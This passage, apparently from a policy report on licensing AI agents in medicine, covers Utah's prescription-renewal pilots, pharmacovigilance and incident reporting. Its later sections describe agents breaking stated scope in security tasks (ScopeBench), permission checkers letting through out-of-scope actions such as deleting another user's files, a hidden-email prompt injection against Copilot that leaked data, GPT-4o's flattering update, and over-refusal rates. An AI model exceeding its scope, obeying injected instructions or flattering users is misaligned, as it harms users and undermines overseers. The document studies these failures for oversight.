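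Critics wanted Doctronic to consult each patient's full medical record, because a pharmacy record shows which drugs patients have collected but not whether, for instance, their kidneys are failing. In a policy memorandum on May 6, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied that ordinary care often falls short of this standard too. A covering doctor may approve a queue of refill requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days or the last quantity dispensed.

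The memorandum acknowledges that this comparison is weak, because emergency doctors can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know her. It also acknowledges that missing records matter most in the care of chronic illness, which is what the pilot is for. The office nevertheless recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and note the reasons of those who decline. It thought a strict requirement would exclude too many of the people the pilot was meant to help, since by one estimate 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

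It was much stricter about particular drugs. Its proposals included the following:

- **Flecainide**, which treats irregular heartbeats, should come off the list.
- **Blood thinners** should require questions about bleeding, other medicines and planned operations before each refill, and any worrying answer should send the case to a doctor. The first refill should last 30 days, with a doctor's visit at about day 90 and up-to-date laboratory results on file.
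- **Steroids** such as prednisone should not be renewable by AI when the original prescription was for a short course. Long-term users should see a doctor by day 60 and every three months after that.
- **Chlorthalidone**, a blood pressure drug that can disturb the body's salts, should require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

These conditions resemble a drug label much more closely than the original agreement does. They also weaken the memorandum's argument against requiring full records, which relied partly on the claim that the formulary already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of slides for the medical board, lists the removal of one drug from the formulary, clearer procedures for others and better requirements on records among the pilot's "enhancements".

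### Who pays when the software is wrong

Utah has promised not to enforce its licensing rules, but patients keep their right to sue. Doctronic must also protect the state from claims that arise from the pilot. The agreement does protect doctors who have no direct contact with the patient from state discipline merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal.

Doctronic's own terms of service, however, said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memorandum, the state office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for AI renewals, because Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgement. According to the slides for the board, changes to the terms have since clarified liability.

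The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* bars Nolla from disclaiming or limiting its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's authorised outputs. It also required the company to submit its user terms to the state before launch. But a right to sue does little for a patient who never learns that a prescription renewal was a mistake, or whose claim is against a start-up that has run out of money. The agreement requires Nolla to have adequate financial resources, which is a weaker safeguard than requiring it to carry a stated amount of insurance.

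Either Doctronic or the state can end their agreement at any time and for any reason. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the state can demand fuller reports and a plan to correct the failure. If the plan is inadequate, the agreement becomes void. This gives Utah more power over a product already in use than the FDA had over Makena. It is less clear whether officials would use that power against a pilot they had publicly defended.

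### What the pilots have found so far

The pilot has moved more slowly than expected in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which predicted in March that it would "swiftly" become one of the first large deployments of an autonomous agent in medicine. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that about seven months after the January launch, doctors were still checking every renewal beforehand.

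In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one doctor accepted 97% of the recommended renewals. When the AI declined to renew and passed the case to a doctor, doctors thought it had been too cautious 31% of the time.

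The 97% figure is generous because second doctors looked only at cases where the first had doubts. They could approve a renewal the first doctor had doubted, but could not catch a bad one the first doctor had passed. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic. The agreement does not require them to reach their own decision before seeing the AI's, a step the second pharmacist takes in the draft safety case for the hospital agent. Utah has started an independent review, which should help with both problems if its reviewers work from the original records.

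According to the state's slides, doctors agreed with the AI about as often as with each other, and most of the disagreements carried mild risk. An earlier status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents after about three months. Outside testers who attacked the system had found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had postponed most measurements of benefit to later stages.

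The early results are reassuring about the AI working with a doctor, but they provide much less evidence about the AI working alone. The company's co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more requests. That might well benefit patients, but the earlier agreement rates would then describe a more cautious system than the one in use.

Sources also disagree about the second stage. The agreement requires doctors to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases. If none of the 1,000 cases contained a serious error, reviewing them all would put the upper bound on the serious error rate at 0.3%. Reviewing only 100 would leave it at 3%, no better than Nolla's first stage.

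Timing is also a problem. Doctronic's 12 months began when the parties signed in October 2025, over two months before the public launch, so most of the first term passed without any evidence from the later stages. Nolla's term began on the day its product became available. Nolla reports that, before the pilot, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, and its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases. The pilot itself is too recent to have produced results.

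Utah is expanding the programme. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports three new pilots in October. One is Nolla's, another would renew prescriptions, and the third would write exercise plans for pelvic floor therapy. The state announced outside evaluators at the same time, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). Officials have asked the medical board to help them assess about 40 further proposals.

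### Federal law and the FDA's own pilot

Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's product may be a medical device that needs the FDA's permission, and that it is uncertain whether software can lawfully prescribe. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. The pilots therefore depend on two agencies choosing not to enforce the law, and a new FDA commissioner could reverse the FDA's position.

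The FDA is experimenting with this approach. In December 2025 it announced TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), a pilot for digital health devices, with or without generative AI, that help manage conditions such as diabetes, chronic pain and depression. Selected manufacturers can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale, while they collect and report data from real use. The agency linked the pilot to a Medicare programme that pays for results, so the public insurer also has a reason to check whether patients improve.

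Britain may go further and make stages part of approval. In September 2026 its National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare recommended staged authorisations, which begin under close supervision and widen as evidence from real use accumulates. The government has not yet put this into law. It would also have to decide how to treat Class I products such as TORTUS, because their manufacturers certify the devices themselves and don't apply for an initial authorisation.

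### Licensing AI like a trainee doctor

Another proposal bases its stages on medical training. Utah's slides list this physician-style licensing as one of four possible long-term models. The FDA would evaluate an AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would handle misconduct afterwards. Bressman and colleagues' proposal for clinical licensure, which appeared at the start of this reference, is similar.

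The comparison with medical residency is attractive because hospitals already know how to give a new doctor more independence as she proves herself, without requiring a trial of thousands of patients before she can write a prescription. Supervisors can see how she handles an unfamiliar case, including whether she asks for help. An agent that too rarely refers cases to a human would be unsuitable for a similar role even if its average accuracy were excellent.

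But a US medical licence is general, so even a psychiatrist can prescribe heart drugs. A licence for agents modelled on it would control who practises but give up most control over the use. Residency also gives evidence about a person, whose abilities change slowly, whereas a developer can replace an agent's model overnight. A new fault then reaches every patient at once, while a careless doctor harms only her own patients. The graduated supervision in residency is worth copying, but not the general licence that follows it.

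### Limited release by a developer

AI companies sometimes stage access themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided against a general release because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about a dozen partners, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The company wanted them to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

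This resembles restricted distribution of a drug, with named recipients and a stated purpose. Like the model tests that Amodei proposes, it suits dangers that come from access to the model. It would do little about an agent's mistakes in a hospital, since a hospital is the kind of respectable organisation that would get access.

Anthropic also chose the recipients, set the conditions and could relax them when it liked. It had commercial reasons both to be careful and to widen access later. No regulator had to agree to the initial limits or to wider access, so a limited release of this kind is a voluntary safeguard rather than a licence.

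### Deciding when to widen a licence

A regulator could improve on Utah's scheme by setting the tests for each stage in advance. The claim in the draft safety case for the hospital agent that compares medication lists was fewer than 1 serious error in 1,000 admissions. A first licence might cover two or three hospitals, with a pharmacist checking every list. Before reducing the checks, a hospital would need 3,000 admissions in which the agent's own draft contained no serious error. Errors the pharmacist caught would have to count, because the pharmacist would do less checking at the next stage.

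The rule should also cover what happens after a failure. With one serious error in *n* cases, the 95% upper bound is about 4.7/*n* instead of 3/*n*, so the hospital would need roughly 4,750 admissions to support the same claim. The regulator has to set that extension beforehand, because an applicant who can keep testing until the record looks good will sometimes pass by luck.

Different uses would need different thresholds, and some should never leave the first stage. For example, renewals of allergy tablets could move on to sampling while a doctor keeps approving flecainide renewals, if too few patients take flecainide to test the agent properly. A significant change to the agent would send it back a stage, though a short comparison with the old version might be enough for a minor update.

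The licence should expire unless the holder produces the promised evidence by a deadline counted from launch, as Nolla's is. But automatic expiry can hurt patients who rely on a service, particularly in places with few doctors. A hospital can put its pharmacists back on full checks within a day, but someone who renews her blood pressure tablets through an app may need weeks to find a doctor. Her final renewal should therefore last long enough for her to get an appointment.

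## Finding harms after approval

An AI agent or a drug can pass every test and still have a rare fault. If a drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has only about a 26% chance of including even one case, and the doctors might blame that case on something else. Regulators therefore continue to collect and analyze evidence of a drug's harms after approval, which is called pharmacovigilance. Some of the evidence comes from doctors, patients and companies who report reactions they suspect the drug caused. The rest comes from health records and insurance claims, which researchers can search even if nobody suspected the drug.

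### The reporting ratio

A regulator with a large pile of reports can look for harms that come up unusually often with one product. Suppose it has 200 reports about a new drug, 20 of which mention liver failure. It also has 5,000 reports about all other drugs, 50 of which mention liver failure. The proportional reporting ratio compares the two shares:

(20 ÷ 200) ÷ (50 ÷ 5,000) = 10% ÷ 1% = 10

*Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* applies typical thresholds for a signal. The ratio must be at least 2, there must be at least three cases, and chance must be an unlikely explanation according to two statistical tests. The invented drug easily meets these thresholds, with a 95% interval for the ratio of about 6 to 16.

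The calculation uses only people who appear in a report, so a ratio of 10 does not mean that the drug makes liver failure ten times as likely, or that 10% of patients suffer it. *Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines* stresses that the number of people who took the product is unknown. The 20 reported cases would be 1 in 500 if 10,000 people took the drug, but 1 in 50,000 if a million did. The ratio can also rise because a newspaper story about liver failure prompts doctors to report more cases.

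A signal is therefore a reason to investigate, but often nobody does, or at least nobody publishes the result. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* found that the vast majority of published signals of this kind had never been verified, which leaves pharmacists unsure whether to take them seriously.

### How much goes unreported

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies that had searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Serious reactions were not reliably reported more often. In hospital studies that looked at them separately, the median unreported share was 95%.

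At the median rate, the 20 reports of liver failure would represent about 330 cases. Across the middle half of rates, they would represent about 110 to 1,000. Underreporting distorts the reporting ratio less than a simple count, because the ratio stays the same if doctors miss an equal share of every reaction to every drug. But in practice they probably report a larger share of reactions that involve new drugs or dramatic symptoms.

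A legal duty to report does not ensure that harms are reported. Swiss health professionals must report serious reactions, but four hospitals with about 55,000 inpatient stays a year averaged only 18 reports a year from 2018 to 2022. Weber, Bartel and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations*, searched the same hospitals' diagnosis codes for admissions that a drug might have caused. They read 814 patients' records and confirmed 200 cases, all from the second half of 2023. They estimate that a full year would yield about 500. Screening a record took a median of one minute, and preparing a report on a confirmed case took eight.

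Training may also help. *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) found that a teaching session with a reminder card and a report form roughly tripled the number of reports, though it rates the evidence as low-certainty. None of the studies it reviewed counted false reports, so some of the extra reports could be false.

### Rofecoxib

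Merck began selling the arthritis painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in May 1999. More than 80 million people took it before the company withdrew it in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attack and stroke.

According to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, the FDA received trial results in June 2000 in which 0.5% of patients on the painkiller rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% on naproxen, an older painkiller. The first explanation was that naproxen protected the heart. A warning went onto rofecoxib's label in April 2002, and the drug stayed on sale until a trial comparing it with a placebo found 16 additional heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients.

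Voluntary reports were poorly suited to finding this harm. Doctors can connect a drug to a rare and strange reaction much more easily than to a common illness. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to suspect a painkiller.

*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether British doctors' records could have revealed the danger sooner. The researchers took about 3,200 rofecoxib users who had had a heart attack, a stroke or heart failure, and compared the three months before each event with earlier periods for the same patient. Patients had been on the drug in 42% of the periods just before an event and 29% of the earlier ones. When the researchers repeated the analysis using only the data available at each anniversary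 of the drug's launch, the link was clear two years after launch.

This result is encouraging, but it makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The researchers knew which harm to look for, and their method exaggerates the risk when use of a drug is rising, as it usually is after a launch. A more conventional comparison between patients needed three years of data, so it would have detected the risk in about May 2002, a month after the label warning. That finding might still have hastened the withdrawal.

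### What counts as an adverse event for an agent

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. If the hospital agent that compares medication lists leaves out a patient's warfarin, a blood thinner, and she has a stroke, that is clearly an incident.

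If the pharmacist catches the same omission, its classification is less clear. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that some definitions of an incident include such near misses, while others, including the OECD's and the EU's, require actual harm. They also found no widely used system for collecting near misses with AI, although other high-risk industries collect them routinely. Near misses would be most of the evidence about a supervised agent, because a good pharmacist catches nearly every serious error before it harms a patient. A regulator that counted only injured patients would learn little about the agent's errors until the pharmacist was tired or absent.

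An agent's record should also include harm it causes while working outside its licence, with a note that the use was unlicensed. Weber and colleagues likewise included overdoses and drug abuse, because the Swiss regulator considers them part of a drug's safety profile.

Repeated errors are harder to count. Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether one wrong entry in the agent's drug dictionary that affects 400 patients is one incident or 400. A regulator could record both numbers, because an engineer has one fault to fix but the error rate depends on how many patients the fault affected.

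### Who notices

A patient who gets a rash after taking a new pill can suspect the pill, but when an agent drafts a medication list and gets it wrong, the patient and her doctor may not know that an agent wrote it. *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Ong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem with AI tools that write up consultations. If nobody corrects an invented detail, clinicians may carry it into later notes, where its origin is no longer apparent. England's health safety investigators, HSSIB, are now investigating hospitals' use of these tools. In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026), their interim chief executive says that adoption is accelerating while the implications for patients are "not fully understood".

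Automatic monitoring and people can each find some failures that the other misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Software can probably detect such failures of computer services more easily than a plausible but mistaken medication list.

A search like the Swiss one may work better for hospitals. Software could look for medicines that staff restored within a few days of an agent's draft, or for admissions with bleeding or clots soon after one. A pharmacist could then read those cases. The search would work only if the hospital marked the agent's entries and kept the mark when staff copied the text.

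### Tracing a failure to its cause

When a drug harms someone, investigators mainly have to decide whether the drug was responsible. With an agent, they also have to find out which part of the arrangement failed. The missing warfarin could have several causes:

| Where the fault lies | What might have happened | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The agent received the full record and overlooked the warfarin | A log of everything the model received and wrote |
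| Software around the model | A new instruction told the agent to skip medicines the patient had not collected recently | A log of changes to the instructions |
| Tools | The link to the pharmacy's records failed halfway and returned part of the list | The data and error codes that the link returned |
| Institution | The pharmacist had twice the usual number of drafts to check | Staff rotas and review times |

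The first three rows draw on *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), the fullest proposal so far for investigating agent failures. The paper divides causes into three groups, and one incident can involve all three. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training and standing instructions. Contextual factors include an unclear task, a broken tool or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are visible failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly, though the term does not imply a human-like mind.

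Their groups have no separate place for staffing or supervision, which the last row covers. Aviation investigators include both, in a scheme that runs from the pilot's mistake back through supervision to the airline's organisation. An investigation for a licence would need to cover them too, because the safety case depends on the pharmacist as well as the agent.

Outsiders usually lack the evidence for such an analysis. In 2025 researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a user's request or had recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. These two faults would probably need different fixes.

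They recommend that an incident report name the exact version of the agent, describe its tools and include logs with sensitive details removed. Developers and deployers should keep the full logs for investigators. The logs should include any reasoning the model writes out, although this does not always match how the model reached its answer. The developer should give investigators secure access to the version involved so they can rerun the case. An investigator could run the hospital agent a hundred times on the warfarin record, with and without the broken pharmacy link, whereas nobody can give the same patient the same drug again under identical conditions.

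Logs may be deleted before a harm is discovered. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some approved customers could arrange for it to keep none. A patient harmed by a missing medicine might return to hospital three months later. Keeping the logs longer could put patients' privacy at risk, because the logs would contain their records, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes identify people in supposedly anonymous data. A licence could require the hospital, which already stores such records, to keep the logs for a year or more.

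### What supplies the denominator

Logging makes an agent's use easier to track than a drug's. A drug company knows how many packets it sold but not who took the tablets, whereas the agent's software can record every admission it handled, along with the version and the type of ward. A regulator could then calculate the rate of reported harms per admission as well as a reporting ratio.

The rate would still be wrong if people missed most of the errors. Suppose hospitals report 30 serious omissions in 600,000 admissions, or 1 in 20,000. If under-reporting were as bad as in the median drug study, the true number would be 500, or 1 in 1,200. If 98% went unreported, as some studies found, the rate would be 1 in 400, well above the draft safety case's limit of 1 in 1,000. The draft's monthly recheck of randomly chosen admissions avoids this problem because the hospital looks for errors in every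 case it selects. But it covers few patients, so rare errors would still be found mainly through reports and searches.

Both numbers have to refer to the same setting. Suppose 20 of 100 reports from kidney wards mention a missing blood thinner, compared with 30 of 1,000 reports from other wards. The share is nearly seven times as high in kidney wards. A regulator that did not know which ward each report came from would see only 50 mentions in 1,100 reports and might find nothing odd.

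### The reporting laws

Legislators in California and New York have required AI developers to report incidents, but they mainly had much larger disasters in mind. The EU's rules are closer to what a licence for agents would need.

| Law | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
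| New York, RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise |

California's law covers four kinds of "critical safety incident": death or injury caused by tampering with or stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A California State Assembly analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A patient's death from a missing blood thinner would almost certainly not qualify.

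New York's 72-hour deadline (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026) is much shorter. But Sidhu and colleagues note that the final version of the law adopts California's definition, so New York regulators would hear sooner about the same narrow set of events.

The EU's definition of a "serious incident" includes a single death, serious harm to someone's health, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. It would cover many ordinary failures of agents in high-risk uses once the duties for those uses begin, from December 2027. For AI that is itself a medical device, Article 73 of the AI Act requires reports only of rights breaches, because device law has its own system for reporting injuries. The Act also requires reports from developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. A 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice called for root-cause analysis, but Ezell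 and colleagues pointed out that the EU had not explained how to do it.

A licensing scheme would need incident reports to cover the setting of use more fully than any of these laws requires. California requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack. A developer might mention a hospital in the description, but there is no separate field for the setting. New York's law, which follows California's closely, appears not to add one. The European Commission's draft template for high-risk systems concentrates on the product, including its registration number and software version. The OECD's reporting framework covers the context of use and how autonomously the system was acting, but it is voluntary.

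Other hospitals may also learn little from the reports. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public cannot obtain California's incident reports through records requests, and that the copies for legislators may omit what companies call trade secrets. The state's first annual report on incidents is due on January 1, 2027. Public databases are open to everyone, but they rely largely on news stories and volunteers, who rarely have an agent's logs.

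A context-specific licence could require each report to name the licensed task, the type of institution, the agent's version and its permissions at the time. The regulator could send each report, with patients' details removed, to every holder of a similar licence. This would be more useful than a shorter reporting deadline alone.

### One update, every copy

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues quote the company's explanation that several changes "had looked beneficial individually" but may have caused the problem together. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

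A drug gains users over months, and one bad batch reaches only some of them, but an update to an AI agent can reach all its users overnight. Suppose 500 hospitals use the medication agent for 20,000 admissions a day between them, and an overnight update to all of them raises the rate of serious omissions from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. Serious omissions would rise from 2 a day to 40. Over the 15-day deadline that California and the EU set for many reports, there would be about 600 instead of 30.

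The developer can also reverse an update everywhere in a day, much faster than a company can recall a drug. Whether this makes up for the faster spread depends on how soon somebody notices the harm.

Releasing each update to a tenth of the hospitals first would help. Those hospitals would handle 2,000 admissions a day and would normally expect one serious omission every five days, but with the faulty update they would have about four a day. Staff could compare each hospital's error rate with its own rate the week before, much as Moslemzadeh and colleagues compared patients with themselves at an earlier time. They could also check the other 450 hospitals to see whether something besides the update had changed. If pharmacists recorded the omissions they caught, the developer could probably stop the release within two or three days.

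## Detecting use outside the licence

Reports of harm reveal off-label use only after something has gone wrong. A hospital could use an agent licensed for medication to plan discharges for a year without an obvious injury, and nobody would have a reason to file a report. A regulator that licenses agents for stated uses therefore needs other ways to detect off-label use. Ong and colleagues count the inability to track such use among the main obstacles to monitoring medical language models.

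Off-label use should in one respect be easier to detect with agents than with drugs. US doctors need not record what a prescription is for, whereas people usually give an agent written instructions, so the purpose often ends up in a log. But the company that holds the log may not know the terms of the licence, and some off-label use looks normal in any log. For example, if a nursing home ran the medication agent with no pharmacist on duty, its requests would look the same as those from a licensed hospital.

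### Who can see what

| Party | What it can usually see | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Requests, outputs and tool calls that pass through its servers | What happens to the output, and whether a person checks it |
| Cloud host | Which customer is running software, and how much computing it uses | What the agent is doing, unless the host also supplies the model and keeps its logs |
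| Deployer | Staff logins, the records an agent opens and the changes it makes | Chatbots that staff use on their own accounts |
| User | The reason for the request | The terms of the licence, and sometimes the fact that an agent is involved |
| Regulator | What licence holders report and inspectors collect | Most everyday use |

The developer has a limited view of how its customers use agents. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message) made by agents that its customers had built on its models. It could not reliably link a customer's separate requests into one session, so it had to judge each action alone. It could not tell whether the financial trades its model ordered were real or simulated, or whether a person reviewed the work later. However, Anthropic can follow a session from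 start to finish in Claude Code, its own coding product.

The deployer is best placed to detect use outside the licence, because it knows who was on duty and which patient each request concerned. But it has a reason not to look closely, since it would be reporting itself.

### Permissions that rule out some uses

If software can enforce a condition of the licence, there is less to detect. For example, the hospital's system already blocks the medication agent from placing orders, and it can also record any attempt. This method is limited because different tasks can need the same access. The agent is allowed to read admission notes and write to a draft area, and it would need little more access than that to draft a discharge plan, which its licence doesn't cover.

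Some coding agents add a softer control called a permission checker. This is usually another language model, which reads each action the agent proposes and decides whether the user has authorised it. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The agents did 128 routine jobs, such as restarting services and deleting old files, and the researchers compared each proposed action with an answer key. The checkers approved 54% to 93% of the out-of-scope actions. They were no more likely to block forbidden actions than permitted ones, though the samples were small.

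Most of these errors came from missing instructions. In one job, the user asked the agent to delete old files but did not say whose, and the checker let it delete another person's. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that were not in the request or in anything the agent's tools had returned. When the researchers added a sentence stating the scope, the checkers approved 8–26% of out-of-scope actions, down from 67–92%, and blocked fewer permitted ones. The agents then repeated all the jobs with the scope stated and proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

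Using a stronger model as the checker did not make up for a missing rule. Two of the products missed about as many out-of-scope actions with the stronger checker as with the standard one. In the third, the stronger checker returned no verdict on the harder cases. The product treats that as a block, so it also stopped a lot of legitimate work.

This is good news for licensing, because a licence states its scope in writing, but it is probably close to a best case. The researchers derived their added sentences from the answer key, whereas whoever writes a licence has to foresee the awkward cases. The checker also needs the relevant facts. Across nine models judging the same actions, stating the scope cut missed actions from 58% to 9%, and also showing the checker the tools' results and details such as each file's owner cut them to 1%. Without a stated scope, the extra information made no overall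 difference. A rule excluding chemotherapy patients, for example, would work only if the checker could see who was receiving chemotherapy.

### Requests the agent should turn down

An agent may also recognise for itself that a request falls outside its job. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) turned language models into 21 narrow assistants, such as a bank's helper and a medical scheduler, and asked each one some questions that belonged to its job and many that did not. The score combines the share of in-scope questions a model accepted with the share of out-of-scope questions it refused, so a model cannot do well by refusing everything.

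None of the 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, scored above about 80 out of 100 in the main English comparison, and Llama-3.1 8B scored 24. Among the best closed models of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 97, and GPT-5 scored 89. The low scores came mostly from failing to refuse improper questions that looked relevant. The large Qwen-3 model refused 99% of the plainly irrelevant questions but only 29% of the ones that looked relevant.

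Adding a reminder after each question to return to the original instructions helped some models and harmed others. Llama-3.3 70B's score rose from 54 to 95, but Gemma-3 27B's fell from 64 to 51 because it began to refuse most of the questions it should have answered.

Even a score of 97 would show little about how well off-label use of a licensed agent can be detected. The improper questions came from a general knowledge exam, so a bank's assistant might be asked about chemistry. Off-label use in a hospital would usually be much closer to the licensed task. An agent licensed to prepare admission lists might be asked for a discharge plan, which draws on the same notes and medicines, and the request could easily seem like part of the job.

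Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether GPT-4 and Llama-3 would stay within a specified use. They told both models to support a doctor's judgement without giving specific directives, because US rules treat software that gives such directives as a medical device. Both models followed this instruction in their final answers about preventive care. In simulated emergencies, such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose, all of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama-3's violated it. Giving the models 48 examples from FDA guidance did not lower the overall rate of violations.

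Both models are now old, and each gave only 25 emergency answers in each version of the test. The study is still useful because every suggestion was clinically appropriate. Telling a bystander to give naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose, is the right answer even if it is outside the software's permitted role. An agent that always refused would stay within its licence but might let the patient die. A licence should therefore state what the agent may do in an emergency and require it to record any such action.

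Newer models still vary a lot in how often they obey a rule that blocks their goal. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 30 security-testing tasks that they could complete only by breaking the stated scope. The models stayed within scope in 34% to 87% of runs. More capable models were not consistently more likely to break it. Claude Opus 4.8 was more capable than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and much more likely to stay within scope. Violations should be rarer when an agent can complete its task within scope.

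The same experiment shows that a monitor has to examine actions as well as results, because checking results alone would miss many apparent violations. An automatic check of whether the agent had reached the forbidden goal proved violations in 4% to 32% of runs, depending on the model. A second AI model, which read the full record of each run, flagged 331 more of the 1,440 runs with a stated scope. In those runs the agent had apparently gone outside its scope but had not reached the forbidden goal.

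### Classifying usage logs

Developers already use AI to sort enormous numbers of conversations by topic. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe Anthropic's method, which works in four steps:

1. A model summarises what each conversation is about and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar summaries.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group.
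4. The system arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from broad subjects to narrow tasks.

For research, the system also discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any description that still contains private information. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, the system put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Sorting 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

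OpenAI's published method has similar protections. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, AI models classified more than a million conversations after removing personal information, and no human read the messages. Researchers could get results only for groups of at least 100 users. That minimum is sensible for research, but it rules out results for a clinic with 30 staff.

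These methods are good at showing broad changes in use. In Anthropic's 2026 data, software engineering made up nearly half of all tool calls, and no other field made up more than a few percent. In a separate analysis of its coding agent, Anthropic found that the share of sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half over seven months, while people increasingly used the agent to run software, analyse data and write ordinary documents. If a regulator had licensed that agent only for fixing code, the licence would have covered a shrinking share of its use.

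When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its own rules, it drops the minimum group size and can trace results to individual accounts. Only a few authorised employees may see these results. The company used this method to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although none of the conversations broke its rules when read alone. The same approach could help with licences by distinguishing routine use from isolated experiments. For example, 300 discharge plans from the same ward would indicate routine use, even though any one of them could be a curious doctor's experiment.

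Clio has two large gaps. It looks for patterns across many conversations, so it isn't useful for finding a single dangerous use. As of 2024, its safety runs also covered only part of the traffic from customers' own software and excluded trusted organisations whose agreements bar Anthropic from retaining their data. Hospitals and banks are the kind of customers that would want such an agreement.

Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and players of Dungeons & Dragons discussing how hard their characters could hit. They had flagged only 31% of one group of role-play conversations that another model rated as concerning.

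### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when off-label use is rare. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of off-label sessions (its sensitivity) and leaves 98% of licensed sessions unflagged (its specificity). The table shows the results for a million sessions.

| Share of sessions that are off-label | Off-label sessions flagged | Licensed sessions flagged | Share of flags that are right |
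|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45,000 | 19,000 | 70% |
| 2% | 18,000 | 19,600 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 19,980 | 4% |

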